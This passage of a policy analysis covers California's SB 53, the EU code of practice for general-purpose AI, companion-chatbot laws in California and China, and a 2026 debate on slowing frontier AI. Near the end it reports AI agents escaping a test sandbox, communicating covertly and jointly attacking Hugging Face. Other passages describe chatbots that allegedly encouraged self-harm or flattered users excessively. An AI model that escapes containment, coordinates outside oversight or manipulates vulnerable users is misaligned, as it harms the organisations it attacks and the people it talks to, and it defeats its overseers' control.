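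On liability for weak safety plans, SB 53 asks less of developers than Anthropic, itself a developer, had proposed. The law resembles the one Anthropic asked for in July 2024, with plans that companies write themselves, penalties mainly for failing to publish or follow them, and 15 days to report incidents. But Anthropic had offered shared liability in exchange if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe, and SB 53 left that out. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. The final law penalises a company for ignoring its plan, but not for writing a weak one.

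Lack of evidence is a good reason not to write a precise capability threshold into law, since nobody could say with confidence which test result should stop a release. But audits produce evidence, and an off switch is useful even when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, so lack of evidence is a poor reason to drop either requirement. Newsom also did not object to design rules in general. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he approved a law requiring safety features in companion chatbots. Dropping audits and the off switch therefore looks more like a concession to industry than a conclusion drawn from the science.

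## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

AI developers in the European Union write their own safety plans, as they do in California, but an EU regulator can demand stronger safeguards and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. The AI Act of 2024 states developers' duties in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, in a co-regulation process with about a thousand participants. Most of the code concerns procedure, but it also forbids companies from releasing models whose risks are unacceptable under criteria the companies set themselves.

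### How the Act and the code fit together

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

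The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

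The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code therefore gives signatories less protection than the safe harbour in the American wiretap law of 1994, under which industry wrote the standard.

Companies had a reason to take part even if they disliked the drafts. If the experts had not finished by 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, the AI Office could have written the rules itself. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI.

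### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

In July 2024, the AI Office invited applications to help draft the code, and it opened the process online on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, companies that build on their models, trade associations, copyright holders, civil-society groups and academics. EU governments followed the work through a board of national representatives, and public bodies from other countries observed.

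Participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them through company governance. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047.

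The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and held meetings and took written comments after each one. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs read the comments and decided what to change, so the participants did not have to reach consensus, unlike the members of an American negotiated-rulemaking committee.

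Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round, starting on 23 October 2024. The Commission justified these by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code, and promised to share the minutes with everyone. Laura Caroli estimated in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, that industry made up only about a fifth of the participants. But the few companies that would have to follow the safety chapter could discuss it directly with the chairs, while most other participants had to share their meetings with hundreds of people. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil-society groups and downstream companies until the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

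### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, providers had to assess only four, and assessing risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, had become optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that belonged to three of the working groups, called this unacceptable and contrary to the Act.

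Industry wanted an even narrower list. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the Disruptive Competition Project of the CCIA, a technology trade association, objected to vague entries such as "harmful manipulation". It argued that a provider could not reasonably assess this risk in a general-purpose model unless the code explicitly tied it to manipulation that only the most advanced capabilities make possible.

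Manipulation stayed on the final list, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry, but the definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models on their own. Providers must also consider other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. This partly met the demands of civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament. This duty is still weaker than the one for the four listed risks, because a provider can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. If the provider decides that it is, it may still judge the risk by looser criteria when measurable ones are unsuitable.

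### The role of outside evaluators

The first draft called for independent experts to test the most advanced models before release. Several industry representatives told the drafters that compulsory outside testing would be burdensome and unworkable, and would go beyond the Act. Providers feared that it would in effect become an official approval system. The second draft therefore limited outside testing before release to a few cases and stated that it was not a "de facto preapproval" regime. Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI still wanted outside testing to be compulsory, and CSIS notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with them.

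The third draft made outside testing a general requirement again. The trade association complained that legislators had explicitly rejected this when they negotiated the Act, but the drafters kept it. Under the final text, qualified outsiders who don't depend financially on the provider must test each model before release, with two exceptions. Under one of these, a provider can go without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after advertising for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

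The other exception is for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". A model that was on sale before the code came out can qualify as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception saves companies from repeating tests for minor updates, but outsiders may never have examined the reference model.

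Some evaluators complained to Schwab and colleagues that they had only days to work. The code would give evaluators much better conditions. It treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Providers must also give outsiders continuing access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning if it has any. Providers cannot normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days.

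### The rule on release

From the first draft on, each provider's safety framework had to explain how the provider would decide whether to go ahead with a model. Under the third draft, providers would inform this decision by comparing the model's risks with criteria they had set in advance. In the final text, which is firmer, Samwald and colleagues write that signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks before proceeding, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model.

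This change is hard to attribute to one party. Civil-society groups generally wanted stricter duties, whereas the trade association objected to any new requirements during development because many models never reach the market. The drafters had also tried softening the language. CSIS observed that the second draft replaced most instances of "signatories will" with "signatories commit to", to stress that the code was voluntary. The detailed measures in the final version use "will" again.

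### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft. The provider first writes a framework for managing risks. It then identifies the risks of a particular model, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harms would be. It compares the results with its own criteria and, if the risks are too high, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

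For each of the four listed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because a test may miss an ability and users may find a way around a safeguard.

Suppose a provider sets its second tier of cyberattack risk at completing 50 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, with a safety margin of 10 percentage points. A new model completes 44 per cent, which is within the margin, so the provider treats it as having reached the tier, adds the safeguards its framework requires for that tier, and tests again. But the provider chose the attacks, the threshold and the margin. A rival could set its second tier at 80 per cent and sell an equally capable model without the extra safeguards.

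The companies made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024, and under the code they still set their own thresholds. But the code also requires each signatory to justify its tiers to a regulator, the AI Office, give the Office its unredacted framework, and explain every later change. Each signatory must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, which gives the Office advance warning. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, but as a signatory it was still committed to the code's rule on unacceptable risk. It could change its criteria, but it would have to justify the new ones to the Office.

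The companies could also bring their tiers closer together. Signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could in principle develop common thresholds, which would give a company with strict tiers less reason to fear a lax competitor.

### Whether the code limits design

The release rule works as a ceiling on capability, but the chapter sets no common ceiling for all companies, so each provider sets its own. Once a provider has set its ceiling, it must either change an unsafe model or keep it off the market.

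The code also requires providers to make their safeguards hard to defeat, but lets them choose which safeguards to use. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering the model's answers. Another example is removing data that might make a model's written reasoning misleading, which would help to preserve monitorability. The code's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut down a model, but the code does not require an off switch like the one in SB 1047.

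The rules on security are more specific. Providers must reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of their systems, and the code's standard method is a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that keeps the model away from other machines. Providers can use a different method if it achieves the same result. This requirement applies to the system around the model and closely resembles the physical containment in the recombinant DNA guidelines. The code has no equivalent of the crippled bacterium, which was safe because of how Curtiss had built it.

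The drafters had good reasons not to prescribe fixed designs. Researchers disagree about which safeguards work, and a detailed rule could be obsolete within a year. Lack of knowledge is a weaker reason for setting no common limit, because the code already expects every company to be able to define a measurable one for itself.

### Complaints from both sides

*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Andrews, reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Michael McNamara, wrote a letter objecting to changes in the code. They alleged that the Commission had allowed duties to inform the public to be removed at the last minute, and that provisions on risk assessment and mitigation had been weakened. They also asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament about such large changes when most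 providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

The final text does little for public transparency. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework or model report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Most of what the AI Office learns from companies therefore isn't made public, and outside researchers can't compare companies' thresholds.

The complaint about access is harder to judge. Providers had more contact with the chairs than most participants did. They did not always get their way, since the final code includes the outside testing they had opposed. But four months passed between the third draft and the final code, and the public saw no version in between. If providers did see the final draft early, they could press for changes when nobody else could respond. Publishing that draft for even two weeks would have removed most of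 the suspicion.

Industry groups complained that the code asked too much. The CCIA said the final version was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, although it acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. An earlier CCIA article had pointed out that companies won't sign a voluntary code if signing brings more duties than staying out. CSIS had warned in January 2025 that a code written against industry would have no legitimacy. The need for companies' support gave them considerable bargaining power, even though they were a minority of the participants.

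The Commission replied that the companies had helped to write the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. The Commission also rejected calls to delay the Act. Although Benifei had signed the letter, he argued that because providers had won important concessions, they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

### Who signed

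The first signatories included some 26 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's list has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, but it still includes those five and Anthropic. Many of the others are small firms that don't build frontier models, so the safety chapter has little bearing on them.

Meta refused to sign the code, though it must still obey the AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice*, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

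Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". Outlook Business (2025) reports that the company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. This is some evidence that at least one frontier developer found the rules on dangerous capabilities easier to accept than the rules on training data. The safety chapter may also burden a company less because it lets each company set its own thresholds, whereas a copyright rule limits what data it can collect.

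### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million.

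A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Bengio, one of the code's authors, sits on the panel, so he now advises on enforcing the code.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and describes supervision until then as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of requests. The Office sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent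 the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

By then the Commission had a more urgent problem. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests in which they wrongly had internet access. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of recalling models, the strongest measure the Act allows (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on companies' reports (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

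In October the AI Office asked both companies how many of these incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. They replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies, and it had not yet fined anyone or restricted a model. A formal case could anger President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

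The companies may have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, and it contains exemptions for research. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it.

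Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. The CCIA attacked this provision, among others, as overreach in 2025. If a court decides that the Act does not cover models that are still being tested, the companies' commitments at that stage will be no more enforceable than the pledges they made in Washington. If the official's reading prevails, the Commission can punish a company after an escape, but it will have little power to make the company build a better sandbox beforehand.

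## Design rules for companion chatbots

The EU's code lets developers choose most of their own safeguards, but California's legislature chose many of the safeguards for chatbots that children use. A law signed in September 2026 will require companies to switch off a chatbot's long-term memory for minors, end each session after an hour unless a parent allows more, and try to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child. Bereaved parents campaigned for such rules, and OpenAI supported the law after opposing a stricter bill a year earlier.

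### The deaths that brought chatbots to legislators

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can keep up a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Companies market some, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends or romantic partners. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can also serve as a companion, because it remembers earlier chats and talks like a person. Surveys suggest that between 50 and 70 per cent of American teenagers have used a companion chatbot.

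Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later testified in support of California's first chatbot bill. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from turning to his family and told him about methods.

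*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for Californian legislators, lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm or violence by teenagers or young adults. Most of these allegations are untested, and a death that follows many conversations with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But the families had transcripts and could show legislators what the chatbot had written to their children, while supporters of California's frontier AI bills had to ask legislators to imagine a catastrophe.

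### SB 243 and how its rules can be checked

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, passed the Senate 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The table lists the law's main design rules, taken from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), and the simplest way for an outsider to check each one.

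| Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is labelled as AI if a reasonable person might think it was human | Open the app and look |
| The company has a protocol to prevent content about suicide, and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Read the published protocol and run test conversations |
| Known minors are told that they are talking to AI, and reminded at least every three hours to take a break | Register as a minor and keep chatting |
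| The company takes reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or urging them into sexual conduct | Run test conversations, though one failure does not prove the measures unreasonable |

The law relies on lawsuits rather than assigning an agency to run these tests. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Early versions of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed them after industry objected.

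The rules for minors had a larger gap. They applied only if the company knew that a user was under 18, so a company that never asked users their age had to do much less.

### The veto of AB 1064

Later on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, Tech Policy Press reported.

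This was a true design limit, but it was nearly impossible to meet. A language model's answers vary, and no developer can rule out a bad one. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations with minors. If minors have a million conversations with it a day, this will happen about once a day, and the company can foresee it. SB 243 required only a protocol and "reasonable measures", which a company can have in place even if its chatbot sometimes fails.

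Newsom said the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products (Newsday, 2025). Critics also complained that it would have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, Axios, 2025). The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Technology companies had lobbied heavily, but Newsom's reading of the bill was plausible. Its supporters could have answered that if a company can't make these products safe for children, a ban is the right result.

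### What the companies changed, and when

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, a week after Raine's parents sued. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress. Meta announced its own controls in October. By then, federal regulators and members of Congress were investigating the industry.

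Character.AI went furthest, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The announcement came a year after Garcia's lawsuit and 16 days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because the bill might keep minors off chatbots altogether.

All these changes came after legal pressure began. The lawsuits probably mattered more than the legislation at first, because the companies faced possible damages before California had passed any law on companion chatbots. But a lawsuit against one company does not bind its competitors.

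### A private deal over a ballot measure

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, which Californians can pass into law by popular vote. The measure included a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely copied SB 243. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026), both texts included a rule that if both passed, the one with more votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure by getting more votes for its own, even if voters approved both.

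On 9 January 2026 the two announced a joint measure. Common Sense gave up the ban on sexually capable chatbots and an unrelated ban on smartphones in schools. OpenAI accepted much more than existing law required:

- Companies would estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18.
- Independent auditors would look for risks to children and report to the state's attorney general.
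- Chatbots could not simulate romantic relationships with children, encourage them to withdraw from family and friends, or claim to be sentient.
- Companies could not aim advertising at children, or sell their data without a parent's consent.

OpenAI also promised at least $10 million for the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. Common Sense gained a well-funded ally that would otherwise have been an opponent, and OpenAI avoided a public fight with a children's charity over teenagers' deaths.

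Groups outside the deal objected to its terms and how it was made. Two organisations that had sponsored earlier technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators that the measure would shield companies from accountability, LAist reported. Another group, Children Now, found "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the merger a significant breakthrough but wanted legislators to handle the matter. The measure would have amended the state constitution, so the legislature could not easily have corrected it later. An open letter in March was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California".

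Common Sense and OpenAI halted the campaign, and the measure never reached voters. Legislators used its framework as a first draft for two parallel bills, one of which, Padilla's SB 1119, became law. Even the industry coalition that opposed the bill's wording preferred this route, telling senators in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that everyone could take part in the legislative process. The private deal also made it hard for OpenAI to oppose in the legislature what it had already offered to put to voters.

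### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets more detailed design limits than any other California AI law discussed so far. By default, a chatbot must not remember earlier conversations with users under 18 or send them push notifications. A session must end after an hour, and a child can spend no more than two hours a day on one company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, but users aged 16 and 17 can reopen stored conversations.

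Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, or telling children to hide their chatbot use from their parents. A separate law signed the same day, SB 867, places a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots for children under 16 (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026).

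The bargaining moved the bill in both directions over the summer.

| | Bill in late June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning a parent** | Within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm, if accounts are linked | For an imminent threat of self-harm, the company warns a linked parent or connects the child to a helpline |
| **Push notifications** | Off during set hours | Off entirely by default |
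| **Flattery** | No "excessively sycophantic" answers | No excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" |
| **Romance** | Ban on obscene material | Ban also covers simulated romantic interest |
| **Audit reports** | Company sends every report to the attorney general | Attorney general can request a report for cause |

Industry groups had complained that "sycophantic" was too subjective. A teachers' union had asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children, and parents' and children's advocates had wanted the bill to borrow from a stricter one in New York. The law partly meets these requests by barring chatbots from claiming a special relationship with a child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, but it does not forbid them to be friendly.

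The provision on warning parents lets companies respond to a threat of self-harm by offering the child a direct line to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. Companies must tell a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These requirements are weaker than some reports suggested. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

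The two-hour cap applies to each company separately, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could talk to them for six hours a day. The timing may also leave a gap. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. As written, neither law will require break reminders during those six months, though the general rules on disclosure and suicide will remain.

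### Why OpenAI and its rivals accepted limits

In 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws would confuse companies and cost too much to follow. A year later one of its vice presidents, Ann O'Leary, was negotiating Adam's Law directly with the people who wrote it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that the talks sometimes grew heated, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Nobody has disclosed which points caused the disputes.

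By September OpenAI was automatically moving anyone it estimated to be under 18 into a product called ChatGPT for Teens (Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). A law requiring similar measures would cost OpenAI relatively little and make its competitors pay for them too. The large DNA companies supported compulsory screening because it gave them the same advantage.

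*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties, but must still determine its users' ages and publish how it does so. Forlini is therefore only partly right that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the law.

The limits were also easier to accept than those in SB 1047 because they apply only to a product's settings for some of its users. A company can impose a one-hour limit without retraining its model or delaying the next one. Children are a small part of the market for the most expensive AI services, and no company wanted to argue in public that children should be able to use a chatbot for hours. The Senate passed an early version of the bill 39–0.

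California's law was less at risk of being overridden by the federal government than other state AI rules. When President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding state AI regulation, he told them to exempt child-safety laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed stricter rules than California's. Their GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require age verification.

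### China's rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026. The draft it published for comment in December 2025 covered adults as well as children. It would have barred companies from designing their services to replace human contact or make users addicted, and required them to remind all users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. If a user spoke of suicide, staff would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another designated person.

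Requiring a human to take over a conversation demands more of companies than anything in the Californian laws. It might save lives, but companies would need trained staff at all hours, and every user would have to accept that a stranger could read their private conversations. China's approach also involved less bargaining with companies. They could comment on the draft, but they could not threaten the regulator with a ballot measure and had little hope of winning a free-speech lawsuit.

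### Evidence that the features work

In 2026 TechNet, a trade group, told California legislators that there was no empirical record showing whether SB 243 was working. TechNet had an interest in delaying a stricter law, but SB 243 was only months old and its first reports were not due until July 2027. Those reports won't settle the question, because they will give the number of crisis referrals, and a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it.

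The Raine case is a reason to doubt that referrals are enough. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The company had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An hourly limit might reduce that problem, and so might the rule on memory, because it would make each conversation start afresh. Both possibilities are inferred from how the systems fail and have not been measured.

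Research on time limits is suggestive at best. In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by voice or text. The people who used it most tended to report more loneliness and dependence at the end. However, the researchers did not set how long each person chatted, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more. The participants were also adults, whereas California's limits are for children.

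The rule on flattery has somewhat better support. Stanford researchers reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot also made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right. They still trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The study is good evidence that the harm is real, but it did not test whether a legal ban on excessive praise would reduce it.

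### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a ban on excessive flattery was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. A company unsure where praise becomes excessive could make its chatbot refuse harmless conversations.

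The Assembly committee's staff replied that a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. They argued that a company's rights are at stake only if the chatbot conveys something a person at the company meant to express, and that developers don't choose the words a model generates. In the Setzer case, a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage and let the lawsuit proceed. The parties then settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

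The staff's argument weakens as developers take more control. Law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors point out that if a small group carefully shapes a model to reflect its own views, the output may count as that group's speech. A company that trains its chatbot on a written constitution could make this claim. Users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. The limits on time, notifications and memory are more likely to survive a court challenge than the list of forbidden remarks, because they apply whatever the chatbot is talking about.

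### Checking everyone's age

A rule for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors, so it has to check adults' ages too. Under Adam's Law, an app will mainly rely on a signal from the user's phone or computer that gives an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, but no name. If that signal isn't available, as often happens when someone uses a website, the company must use another method. Regulations the attorney general proposed in May 2026 would permit facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic techniques that confirm a person's age and reveal nothing else, but a checkbox that says "I am over 18" would not be enough.

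Privacy advocates object to making adults identify themselves before they can discuss illness, sex or politics with a chatbot. In response, the legislature let companies skip age checks if they give every user the protections designed for children. But adults would then be limited to two hours a day until the company knew they were not children, so most companies will probably choose to check ages.

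The checks will also make mistakes. Suppose one user in ten is a minor, and the software correctly identifies 95 per cent of minors and 95 per cent of adults. Of every 1,000 users, it would flag 95 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it treated as minors would be adults. Those adults would have to show identification or accept the limits, while five minors would go unprotected. A device's age signal avoids facial analysis but depends on the age somebody entered when setting up the account. A child using a parent's old phone may count as an adult, and the company could rely on that signal.

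## The 2026 dispute over limits on self-improving AI

California's chatbot law restricts a product's settings for children but not the underlying model. In late 2026, companies and lawmakers were arguing over limits on the models themselves and on how quickly a developer may use one model to build the next. On 30 November, Anthropic called for a mandatory waiting period between model generations, and OpenAI called for a ceiling on capability that could rise over time. By early December, Congress had enacted neither, and its members disagreed about what a federal law should contain.

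### The July break-in and the employees' letter

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work alone, had found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances in the test but helped the group.

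Sam Altman, who had long favoured fast development, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could sign it without believing that one was needed yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway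 nuclear chain reaction and calling for a coordinated slowdown.

The employees turned to the government because most of them could not stop their companies' training runs, whereas the biologists who called a halt in 1974 could stop their own experiments.

### Amodei's essay of September

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two main reasons were the July attack and the fact that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

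He had not been convinced in 2023 that a slowdown made much sense. Models were then too limited for researchers to study deception or loss of control seriously. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be valuable, because researchers could use it to improve alignment, testing and methods for understanding what happens inside a model. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, agreements among companies and governments, and eventually international coordination that included China.

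VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. The White House accord that followed on 29 September set no limit on pace.

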